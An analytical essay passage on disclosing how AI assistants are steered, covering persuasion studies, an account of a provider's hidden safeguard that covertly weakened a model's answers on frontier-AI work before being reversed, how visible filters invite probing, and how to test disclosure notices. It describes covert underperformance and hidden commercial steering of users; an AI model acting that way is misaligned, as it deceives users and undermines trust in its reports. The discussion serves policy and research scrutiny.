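Most of these studies measured the effect of one short session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

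Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers equate these shifts to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The results don't show that openness made the persuasion 20 times as effective, because the conversations also differed in other ways. The open chatbot tried to persuade from the start, whereas the covert one had to wait for the subject to arise and then argue without being obvious. People in the third group therefore probably saw far more argument about the policy. Their conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time to fade. The amount of argument could matter a great deal. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side changed people's answers, while models left to their natural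 political lean had no detectable effect.

Nobody used the covert chatbot after learning what it was doing. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers could give two groups that same chatbot and tell only one about its instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their campaign bot.

The eight-week study shows that hidden steering can have very little effect, which leaves little for disclosure to weaken. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly contrasts AI's strong results in studies with the lack of evidence that it persuades people outside them. But this reassurance applies less to shopping, because the bakery owner raises the subject herself when she asks which program to buy, and in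 the book experiment even discreet promotion made a large difference.

### Two readings of a persistent effect

When the chatbot in the fund experiment promoted the better fund, 87% of people chose it, compared with 64% of those without advice. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot's effect was not significantly weaker when it belonged to a bank with a disclosed interest. A bank that steers customers toward the better fund could therefore disclose its stake and expect to keep most of the benefit.

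But because the effect persists, the notice doesn't protect people when the bank promotes the worse fund. Among people who knew about the bank's interest and whose chatbot promoted that fund, only 35% chose the better one. They did much worse than people who had no adviser. The bank can't defend this result as a matter of taste, because the other fund paid more in every case. A regulator that accepted the notice as sufficient would leave those investors worse off than if the bank had offered no chatbot.

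The nudge meta-analysis, in which disclosure did not weaken nudges on average, is also consistent with both readings. Which one applies depends on whether the provider can defend the steering, and the size of the remaining effect can't show that. It also can't show that users approve of the steering, because someone may follow disclosed advice either because she finds it sound or because she doesn't know how to correct for it.

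Where a notice does weaken steering, it can protect people from manipulation but also make honest persuasion less effective. For example, a warning that halves the influence of a dishonest campaign might also halve that of a health service giving accurate advice about vaccines. Orchinik and Rand did not test persuasion for good causes, and they call for research on how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

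Correcting what a chatbot said may protect people better than telling them it was biased. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could both raise and lower belief, and people trusted AI more after it had promoted the conspiracy than after it had argued against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, whereas explaining the writing assistant's bias afterwards had not undone its effect. Instructing the model to give only accurate information also made it much less able to promote conspiracies. The bakery owner might likewise benefit more from an accurate comparison of Tallybook with its rivals than from a label, and the company could have the assistant give her that comparison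 from the start.

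## Judging safeguards that disclosure makes easier to evade

Disclosure can also weaken steering by helping people evade it, as with the forger who wants a picture of a real surgeon. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5, and at first chose to announce a safeguard but hide each use of it.

### What Anthropic announced and what it hid

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but it has extra safeguards for general release. Most of these safeguards used visible fallback, which means passing a request to another model and telling the user. For instance, if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

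For requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind, Fable would instead answer itself, but less well than it could. This safeguard covered work such as designing the chips or building the systems that train these models. In the original wording, preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it would weaken the answers through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and that users would not see this happen. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

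According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added the restriction because it worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also stop developers willing to break those terms.

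News reports got some of these facts wrong. Critics learned of the restriction from the system card, and the hidden version did not pass requests to another model. But according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction, and Fable quietly passed requests to a lesser model. The restriction is also easy to confuse with the safeguard against distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities. The distillation safeguard was visible from the start. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to inform users whenever this safeguard triggered.

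### A weakened answer looks like an honest failure

The software developer Jonathon Ready trains small AI models for his own travel app. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a post whose title Willison borrowed, Ready (2026) imagined getting bad advice from Claude about one of these models. Claude might be confused, the problem might have no solution, or the hidden restriction might have weakened the answer. He would explain the problem again in the first case, give up in the second and use another company's model in the third, but he couldn't tell which case he was in.

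Anthropic reported in the system card that early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. It mentioned this out of concern for the model's welfare, and said the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress. A customer who saw such failures would probably have taken them for a bug.

Ready also couldn't tell where the restriction began. Anthropic gave examples of frontier development but no clear boundary, and small companies now use techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago. He mistakenly wrote that the safeguard affected 0.03% of developers, when Anthropic had said 0.03% of traffic. The correct figure wouldn't have helped him much, because he still couldn't have known whether his own requests were affected.

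Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters, though they were frustrating. He asked in Interconnects why requests about AI research didn't get a visible filter too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user "categorically misaligned" and said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared for people developing AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the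 argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

A notice would address most of Ready's complaint and part of Lambert's. It would not address Howard's at all, because Anthropic could tell every rival exactly when it was refusing to help and still keep the advantage for itself.

### Anthropic's reason and its reversal

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard to release Fable quickly, a decision it now called "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for.

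The explanation makes sense up to a point. Someone who sees a notice each time a request fails can adjust the next one, so the company has to block a wide margin of similar requests to catch the adjusted version. If he sees no notice, a narrow filter may be enough. But the secrecy may have worked least well on the people it was meant for. A large AI laboratory has experts who can recognize a poor answer and can afford to check, while Ready is much less likely to notice.

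Anthropic's approach to biology also weakens the case for hiding safeguards. Anthropic thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, yet the filter it used there was visible and blocked almost everything. It hid the safeguard only for AI development, where it admitted it was uncertain about the danger. If the size of the danger had justified secrecy, biology would have been the more obvious place for it. Presumably Anthropic was reluctant to block AI development as broadly because so many of its customers write software.

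The system card's changelog records the change on 11 June. Flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps now go to an Opus model, and the app tells the user which model answered. By default, developers using Fable through the API get a refusal that includes the category of reason, but they can choose automatic fallback instead. As with rewritten prompts, developers might not pass this information to their users.

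Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Lambert added a note to his post that praised the speed of the change but said it had not fully restored trust.

### The four questions

Anthropic had an arguable case for restricting help to rivals, though the restriction also protected its commercial lead. Hiding each use of the restriction was harder to defend. Luban's version of Kant's publicity test discounts resistance from people who want to evade a safeguard, but much of the resistance came from customers who wanted to know whether the product was working properly, and they had good reason to object.

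Anthropic had stated the policy in a passage of a 319-page document. Critics found it within hours, which is a point in favour of publishing even in an obscure place, but most customers would never have read it.

**Could a user tell when it applied?** No, and Anthropic intended this.

**A public rule only partly covered the secrecy.** Anthropic had said publicly that it would hide these interventions, which is roughly what Luban's second-order publicity requires. But the rule was too vague for Ready to know whether it covered his work. A Fable user would also never have learned that Anthropic had weakened an answer, whereas the café owner eventually finds out about the inspection.

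The visible version of the restriction changes the third answer to yes. It doesn't change the argument about whether Anthropic should restrict its rivals, except that people who run into the restriction can now give examples.

### Counting the mistakes

A partly invented example makes Anthropic's trade-off easier to judge. Suppose Fable receives 10 million requests. The hidden safeguard, which affects 0.03% of requests, would weaken 3,000 answers. Suppose also that a visible filter would have to be so much broader that it wrongly stopped 1% of requests, or 100,000. Even if all 3,000 hidden interventions were mistakes, the visible filter would make about 33 times as many.

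The mistakes differ in what they cost and who can put them right:

| Mistake | What it costs | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden safeguard weakens an honest user's answer | She may rely on bad advice, or spend hours looking for a fault in her own work | Only the provider, which won't hear from her because she doesn't know |
| Visible filter stops an honest user's request | A weaker answer, or an interrupted task | She can use the weaker answer, rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, and the provider can improve the filter |
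| Either safeguard misses a request it should have caught | Faster progress by a developer with poor safeguards, if Anthropic is right about the danger | Only the provider, if it notices the misuse later |

Suppose a tenth of the hidden interventions, 300 in all, affected people who were not developing frontier models, and a visible false alarm takes two minutes, enough to read the notice and decide whether the older model's answer will do. The 100,000 false alarms would then waste about 3,300 hours. The 300 hidden mistakes would waste as much if each wasted about 11 hours. Someone who reads a poor answer and moves on loses far less, but an engineer who builds a training system on bad advice could easily lose more.

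This calculation leaves out everyone who got a full answer but suspected otherwise. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million requests concern machine learning, and the people who made them have read about the policy. If they spend two extra minutes checking each answer for sabotage, they lose as much time as all the visible false alarms take up. Announcing a policy while hiding when it is applied is especially likely to cause this suspicion, because people know that some answers are weakened but not which ones. With visible fallback, a user who sees no notice can assume that the restriction didn't affect her answer, if she trusts the company to show one.

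The missed requests could outweigh everything else, because a few thousand wasted hours would hardly matter if one of those requests helped a reckless developer cause a disaster. The better safeguard would then be the one that misses less, and it isn't obvious which one does. A hidden filter is harder to probe, but it has to recognise its targets precisely. A broad visible filter reveals more to evaders, but it leaves them fewer ways around it because it blocks more.

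On these figures, the hidden safeguard is better only if its mistakes are rare and do little harm, and the policy doesn't make many people suspicious. Anthropic could estimate how often its classifier was wrong, but it evidently misjudged how much suspicion the policy would cause.

### What happened to the visible safeguards

On 12 June, a day after the changelog entry, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, for reasons unrelated to the hidden safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, and it could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software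 flaws that other public models could also find. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that customers got Fable back on 1 July.

The suspension shows that people look for ways around a safeguard as soon as a model is released, but it doesn't show that Fable's notices helped them. Anthropic's statement describes the testing and monitoring it relied on instead of secrecy. The company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none of the testers had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, so it also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect successful attacks. Monitoring reduces privacy, but it can catch misuse without weakening anyone's answers.

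Visible safeguards caused the false alarms that Anthropic had predicted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says that in the weeks after Fable returned, users reported that harmless requests were triggering fallbacks and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. These complaints covered all the visible safeguards, of which biology was the most notorious, so we can't tell from them how often the filter for AI development was wrong.

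A coding test in the system card better shows how much fallbacks can lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5, which fell back to Opus in 20.9% of trials, scored 84.3%. The safeguards removed more than two-thirds of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Some of those fallbacks may have been correct by Anthropic's standards, but the tasks came from a public benchmark, not real attacks.

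Anthropic reduced the false alarms once it had time. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks to a less capable model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now reach Fable, while virology and toxicology research still goes to the less capable model.

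If the invented filter improved as much, its 100,000 false alarms would fall to 15,000. The two safeguards would then waste the same total time if each of the 300 hidden mistakes wasted 100 minutes, instead of 11 hours. So the advantage of a narrow hidden safeguard is greatest at launch and shrinks as the visible one improves. A company that hides a safeguard to save time should be able to say when it will stop hiding it.

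Later models kept the visible approach. In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 described tests in which requests blocked for biology or AI research fell back to Opus 5. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though Anthropic left a wide safety margin because the newer model was more capable. Users whose requests fell back to Opus 5 got a less capable model, which in the tests also behaved slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on several measures of alignment.

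For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the safeguards send many flagged cybersecurity and biology questions to less capable models, and that teams doing legitimate work in these fields can apply for adjusted safeguards. The wording of 9 June is therefore out of date, even if a recent report quotes it as Anthropic's current policy.

### Publishing a rule, giving notice and revealing detection

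A company that says disclosure would help people evade a safeguard needs to specify which kind of disclosure it means, because some kinds help evaders much more than others. It can publish the rule, tell people when it applies the rule, or reveal how it detects the requests that the rule covers.

**Publishing the rule** helps evaders least. A rival laboratory that reads "we restrict help with developing frontier language models" learns to expect a restriction, but not how to avoid it. It may decide not to use Fable for that work. Anthropic counted on this to some extent, expecting its safeguards to give other frontier developers less reason to use the model for major AI research. A safeguard can deter only people who know about it, so publishing the rule can strengthen its effect.

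**Giving notice** shows someone whether a particular request was caught. A patient evader can learn little from one notice, but can learn roughly where the boundary lies from a long series of them. Anthropic was right about this risk. But without notice, an honest user can't tell a restriction from a failure, and the notice need not include exactly what triggered it. For example, developers receive a category from the API that identifies the kind of restriction but not the part of the request that triggered it.

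Revealing how detection works helps evaders most, because someone who knows exactly what a classifier looks for can plan around it without trial and error. Honest users seldom need that much detail, though an outline can be useful to them. Anthropic explains in the Fable 5 card that a first check screens all traffic for signs of harmful cybersecurity work in the model's activations, and that a second classifier examines whatever looks suspicious. In August it published a diagram showing that it blocks some probably harmless biology requests as a safety margin. Users can learn from these descriptions why an innocent question might trigger a fallback, but not which questions will.

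In its June explanation, Anthropic argued against giving notice but gave no reason to keep the rule vague. The company could have hidden each use of the safeguard and still told Ready whether training a small model for a travel app counted as frontier development.

The notice in the doctor app would help a forger, but an honest surgeon also needs it to know why her name is missing from her conference poster.

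## Testing whether disclosure changes the effect in a particular product

To find out what a notice does to steering in its own product, a provider has to run an experiment there.

Suppose the company behind the bakery assistant also sells automatic backup of customers' accounts for $2 a month. The system prompt contains a hidden instruction to recommend the backup whenever someone asks about record-keeping. The company thinks this is defensible because small businesses do lose their records, but it wants to know whether the recommendation would still work if customers knew about the instruction.

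### Three groups, and sometimes a fourth

The company randomly divides its customers into three groups. The first uses the assistant without the instruction. The second uses it with the instruction and no notice. The third gets the same instruction plus a line beside the answer: "We instruct this assistant to recommend our backup service, which costs $2 a month." The company then follows five steps:

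1. Before starting, it writes down the main outcome, the largest loss of effect it would accept and how it will analyse the results.
2. It assigns whole accounts, not single chats, so that nobody sees the notice on Monday and not on Tuesday.
3. It runs all the groups at the same time. Salvi and colleagues tested their hidden promotion in January and the labelled version in February, so something other than the label could have changed in between.
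4. It keeps the model from learning which group a customer is in. In their experiment on campaign chatbots, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never sent that information to the server running the chatbot, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to the notice.
5. It counts every customer in the group she started in, even if she stops using the assistant.

Without the first group, the company couldn't tell whether the recommendation had any effect to begin with. If 55% buy backup whether or not they see the notice, either the recommendation still works when disclosed or it never worked. Drug researchers face the same problem when they compare two treatments. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that the scientifically best design also includes a placebo group.

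Including a group that receives no persuasion can also change how much of the effect disclosure appears to remove. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no such group, so they measured how far each person's view moved during the study. Views moved 12.6 points without a notice and 6.3 with the chatbot's instructions on display, which suggests that the notice halved the effect. But if views would have drifted 3 points anyway, the chatbot's own effect was 9.6 points without the notice and 3.3 with it, so the notice removed about two-thirds of the effect.

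Guessing the baseline is risky. *Transparent by choice* used a baseline of 20%, the share who would pick the default if people chose among the five study lengths at random, but people seldom choose that way. The first group should also have no steering, rather than steering in the opposite direction. In a study reviewed in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), 12.1% of people chose a socially responsible pension fund when the form preselected nothing, and 6.5% when it preselected an ordinary fund. Using the second figure as the baseline would overstate the effect of preselecting the responsible fund.

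A fourth group, which sees a notice but gets no steering, is useful when the notice might change choices by itself. The company's notice mentions a price, which could put people off, but it also advertises the backup, which could attract them. Suppose uptake is 40% with no instruction, 55% with the hidden one and 49% with the disclosed one. If the fourth group's uptake is 34%, the notice lowers uptake by 6 points whether or not the company steers, and the instruction still adds 15. If it is 40%, the notice has reduced the instruction's effect from 15 points to 9.

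The original notice would be false for the fourth group, so both groups with notices would need wording that is true for everyone, such as "This assistant may recommend our own paid services." Comparing two differences also takes about twice as many people per group as comparing two percentages, so the fourth group is worth adding only if the result would change what the company does.

### What to record

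| Record | In the backup test |
|---|---|
| Output | Whether each answer recommended backup, and how strongly |
| Choice | Whether the customer bought backup within 14 days and still had it after 60 |
| Belief | How likely she thinks she is to lose her records |
| Reading and understanding | How long the notice was on screen, and whether she can say who wanted the recommendation |
| Attempts to undo the steering | Requests to ignore instructions, questions about rival services, cancellations |
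| Trust | Separate ratings of the assistant and the company |
| Return | Days of use over the next two months |

The saved answers show whether the steering was the same in both groups. A customer who reads the notice may ask about it, and the model may respond by defending the backup or may stop mentioning it. Such a change is part of the effect of disclosure, but the company needs to know it happened.

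The company should ask about the notice after people have made their choice, because asking "Did you notice any steering?" beforehand would alert the hidden group. It should ask every group, because some people report notices they never saw. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 97.8% of people who saw the AI label said they remembered it, but so did 29.5% of people who saw no label. The company should also ask what the notice meant, because remembering a notice is easier than understanding it.

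A measure can't show a difference between groups if almost everyone gives the same response. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their test of how much people valued the book they had chosen, nearly everyone gave it up for $2. At $1, about 35% kept it, so the groups had room to differ.

### The first notice and the hundredth

Customers may read the first notice carefully and ignore the hundredth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their own notice might fade this way. Customers might also become more suspicious as they see more notices.

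People buy backup only once, so testing this requires a choice that recurs, such as whether a baker follows the assistant's suggestions to chase unpaid invoices. Those suggestions might appear twice a day, six days a week. The company could run the three groups for eight weeks and then start showing the notice to a random half of the hidden group. In week nine, some customers would be seeing their first notice and others perhaps their hundredth, but all would have used the assistant for the same length of time. Comparing a customer's first week with her ninth would be less informative, because she would also have learned other things about the product. The company should include people who have stopped using the assistant, since those who stay for a hundredth notice are probably the ones who minded it least.

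Long tests can also leave many people with little or no steering. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, the chatbot argued its case only when the subject came up naturally. This is realistic, but it can make a notice's impact look smaller. If half the bakery customers never ask about record-keeping, a notice that reduces the effect by 8 points among those who do will reduce it by only 4 points across the whole group. The company can avoid this by recording when the instruction would first apply, in all three groups, and analysing only the customers who reach that point.

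### How many people the test needs

Suppose the hidden instruction raises uptake of backup from 40% to 55%. The company puts 200 people in each group and finds that uptake is also 55% with the notice. It might announce that disclosure made no difference.

The 95% interval for the difference between the hidden and disclosed groups is about 10 points either way:

1.96 × √[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 200] ≈ 0.098

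The steering added 15 points, and the result is consistent with disclosure removing 10 of them. The experiment could therefore have failed to detect a loss of two-thirds of the effect.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the groups don't differ and checks whether the data contradict this. A small experiment rarely provides enough data to do so, which makes "no significant difference" an easy result to get. A non-inferiority test assumes instead that disclosure reduces the effect by at least a stated amount, called the margin. The company can claim that the loss is smaller than the margin only if the whole 95% interval for the loss is below it.

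With a margin of 5 points, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*h*(100 − *h*) + *d*(100 − *d*)] / [*m* − (*h* − *d*)]²

This is the formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, with different letters. Here *h* and *d* are the true percentages who buy backup in the hidden and disclosed groups, and *m* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ is 1.960 for a one-sided 2.5% test, which means that if disclosure really costs 5 points, the company will wrongly claim a smaller loss in only 2.5% of experiments. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, which means that if disclosure really costs nothing, the test will succeed four times out of five. If both groups are at 55%,

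*n* = 7.85 × (2,475 + 2,475) / 5² ≈ 1,550.

With 200 people in each group, the test would have only about a 17% chance of showing that disclosure reduces the effect by less than 5 points, even if disclosure didn't reduce it at all. If disclosure reduces the effect by 2 points, which the company would readily accept, the test needs about 4,300 people per group to show that the reduction is less than 5.

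| People per group | Observed change with notice | 95% interval | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 points | −10 to +10 | Very little |
| 1,550 | 0 points | −3.5 to +3.5 | Any loss is smaller than 5 points |
| 1,550 | −3 points | −6.5 to +0.5 | Disclosure may cost nothing, or more than 5 points |
| 1,550 | −4 points | −7.5 to −0.5 | Disclosure costs something, possibly more than 5 points |

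The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results, and for a reason other than convenience. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, and says it is bad practice to pick an arbitrary margin so that a trial of practical size can meet it. A margin of 5 points is a third of the estimated effect, but that estimate is uncertain. If it came from a pilot with 200 people per group, the true effect could be as low as about 5 points, and disclosure could then remove all of it without exceeding the margin.

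Rauchfleisch and Jungherr followed this approach for their AI label, deciding in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would count as practically none. Their interval, about −2 to +2, fell within that range. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points, so their nonsignificant drop of 5.7 points does not settle whether the labels helped.

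If the notice is meant to protect customers from steering that works against them, the company should compare the disclosed group with the unsteered one. It would then need to show that uptake with the notice is close to the unsteered group's 40%.

### Ways the test can mislead

Careless work usually makes it harder for researchers to get the result they want, but it can help them in a non-inferiority test, because most kinds of carelessness make the groups look alike.

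The simplest way to pass is to write a notice that few customers read. If 30% of customers read it and it lowers their uptake by 10 percentage points, the whole group's uptake falls by only 3 points. The company may correctly predict what this notice will do, but it can't claim that informed customers still follow the recommendation. To check that, it can give another random group a notice they can hardly miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their notice on the screen for at least 10 seconds before people could continue. This is better than looking only at people who remember the notice, since they may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with.

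People may not understand even a prominent notice. Salvi and colleagues scored people on how accurately they identified the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias. People who had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels averaged only 35.1%. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

The company can also word the disclosure to flatter itself. "We recommend backup because we care about your business" would probably sell more backup than the notice that mentions the $2. If the company tests the first and publishes the second, its results don't apply to the notice customers see. It should test the wording it intends to use, including the statement of its own financial interest.

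Testing on customers who volunteer to try new features causes a similar problem. They may already like the company and want backup, so they have no reason to resist. The company should recruit ordinary customers and ask them well beforehand, among other questions, whether they want backup. Bruns and colleagues suggest that people's existing preferences may determine how easily a nudge influences them, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their notice worked differently on people who already supported the policy.

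Lemken points out that a notice could change who buys without changing how many do, and these earlier answers also help with that problem. For example, the notice might dissuade 80 people who never needed backup and persuade 80 who did. The totals would match even though the notice had done a lot of good.

A company can completely miss a drop in uptake if its analysis leaves out people who quit after reading the notice. Suppose 775 of the 1,550 people in the disclosed group buy backup, which is 50%, and another 150 read the notice and close their accounts. If the company excludes those 150, uptake becomes 775 out of 1,400, or 55%, the same as in the hidden group. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 6.3% of people without a notice dropped out, compared with about 8% in each group with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Bakery owners may leave more readily because they haven't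 signed up for a study.

Finally, customers may tell each other about the instruction, for example by posting a picture of the notice online. If the hidden group learns about it, the difference between the groups shrinks. The company should watch for this and record the date it happens.

### What the company owes the hidden group

The group that isn't told about the steering gets the treatment whose legitimacy is in doubt. If the company already steers everyone secretly, the test makes nobody worse off than before, but that doesn't justify the secrecy. If the steering is new, the company is concealing it from these customers only to learn from them.

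The company should therefore test only steering it believes it could defend, where the stakes are small and reversible. Someone outside the product team should review the plan and be able to stop it. Steering users toward a backup service that costs two dollars a month might qualify, but a hidden push toward a worse investment fund would not. To study the fund case, the company could use imaginary purchases, or leave out the group that gets hidden steering and compare disclosed steering with none.

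Academic researchers usually ask for consent in general terms. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and a university review board approved the plan. Accepting an app's terms of service is much weaker consent, since few people read them and they may not mention experiments. The company could instead invite customers to join a panel, explaining that it sometimes varies the assistant's instructions and will reveal the details afterwards. This is like the city's published rule about trials of suggested gifts. But then even the "hidden" group would have had a general warning, so the company would learn only what a specific notice adds to that warning, which may be less than it would add for an unsuspecting customer.

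The unsteered group can also be harmed, because if backup is as valuable as the company claims, some bakeries may lose their records because nobody recommended backup to them. The European Medicines Agency accepts placebo groups more readily when a temporary delay in treatment does no lasting harm. That is a reason to keep this test short and to tell the unsteered group about backup when the test ends.

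Afterwards, the company should tell everyone in the hidden group what the instruction was, why it was there and when it applied. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explained all the versions of their experiment to participants and repeated that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues also let people change their minds about keeping the book. The bakery company can offer a one-click refund and cancellation, and count how many customers keep their purchase after a full explanation. It should also send the explanation by email, because some of these customers will have stopped using the assistant.

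An explanation may not be enough if the steering changed what people believe. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, correcting the chatbot's claims reversed its effect. So if the assistant exaggerated the risk of losing records, the company should also send the accurate figures.

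## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

Once a company has tested how a notice affects its steering, it has to decide which facts to give users, the public and auditors. It can choose among six main forms of disclosure, which differ in what a user can do with them.

| Form of disclosure | What a user can do with it | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended behaviour | Complain that the product breaks the company's own rule | How the company produces the behaviour |
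| Full system prompt | Read the exact instructions, or rely on a journalist who tests them | What the company does outside the prompt |
| Log of changes | Connect a change in the answers with a change in the instructions | Anything the company leaves out of the log |
| Rewritten prompt beside the output | See what happened to her own words and correct it | Why the company rewrites prompts |
| Notice in the moment | Discount the answer, rephrase, appeal or go elsewhere | Usually, the exact instruction or trigger |
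| Access for auditors only | Rely on someone else's findings | Whatever the auditors can't publish |

Some forms of disclosure are more useful together. If a company's public statement promises impartial advice but its system prompt tells the assistant to recommend Tallybook, anyone who reads both can see the contradiction. Someone who reads only the statement would have to infer it from the assistant's answers.

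### What the companies publish

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts, while OpenAI publishes a long statement of how it wants its models to behave. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared five developers and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems.

Anthropic also keeps a log of changes. The Future of Life Institute counted four updates to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and one for each of five other models. It also cites Willison's finding that the published text omits the descriptions of the model's tools, such as web search. Those descriptions can affect when the assistant searches and what it looks for, so they are part of the steering. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used when web search is on, so if a customer always leaves search on, the published prompt is not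 the one used in their chats.

xAI posts its prompts on GitHub. The Future of Life Institute describes them as the full text used across the Grok products, which the gap exposed in July 2025 shows is too generous. Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the collection by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically on release. That would prevent accidental omissions, though xAI could still add text by some other route.

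OpenAI's statement in its *Model Spec* (2025) covers more than a system prompt would, but in less detail. The company promises users of its own products further transparency when it changes a model's behaviour significantly, for example through system messages or because of local law, but it decides what counts as significant. It has also committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, so anyone who caught ChatGPT favouring a sponsor could quote a public promise.

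OpenAI says the statement describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and monitoring. The statement usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so if ChatGPT departs from it, a reader can't tell whether the model has failed or the described behaviour hasn't been introduced yet. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that measure the gap between the statement and the model's behaviour, and it logs revisions to the statement. The August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on false premises, a new section on capabilities and limits, and "a few other small changes". Readers can identify those small changes by comparing the earlier versions, which are public.

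Developers who build on OpenAI's models get a weaker promise. OpenAI says it may insert system messages into their requests and that developers may not know about them. It encourages developers to follow its transparency principles but doesn't require them to. The company behind the bakery assistant can't disclose steering it doesn't know about, so it should ask its supplier, preferably in the contract, to report any added instructions.

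Google shows developers some rewritten image prompts, as described earlier, but the Future of Life Institute found no published instructions for Gemini. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how Google lengthens image requests than about the instructions it gives its main assistant.

Auditors can see things that none of these companies publishes. In November 2026 OpenAI described a pilot in which outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This arrangement suits safeguards that would be easier to evade if their details were public. It might not catch paid recommendations, because auditors hired to look for dangerous behaviour may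 have no reason to read sponsorship contracts.

### What users said they wanted

Neumann and colleagues conducted the fullest study of what users want to know about system prompts. They first examined what the prompts contain, using 1,309 that they collected in July 2025. About 85% were for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for one purpose, such as teaching beginners German. Only 32 came from official sources, including Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft. Most of the rest came from public collections that included leaked prompts.

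The researchers coded 41 prompts by hand and then used a language-model tool to find themes in the whole set. They settled on seven topics: the AI's role, its abilities, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, technical operation, values, and answer quality. The same seven appeared in both general-purpose and single-purpose prompts. The collection can't show how common commercial steering is, because it contains only prompts that someone published or extracted.

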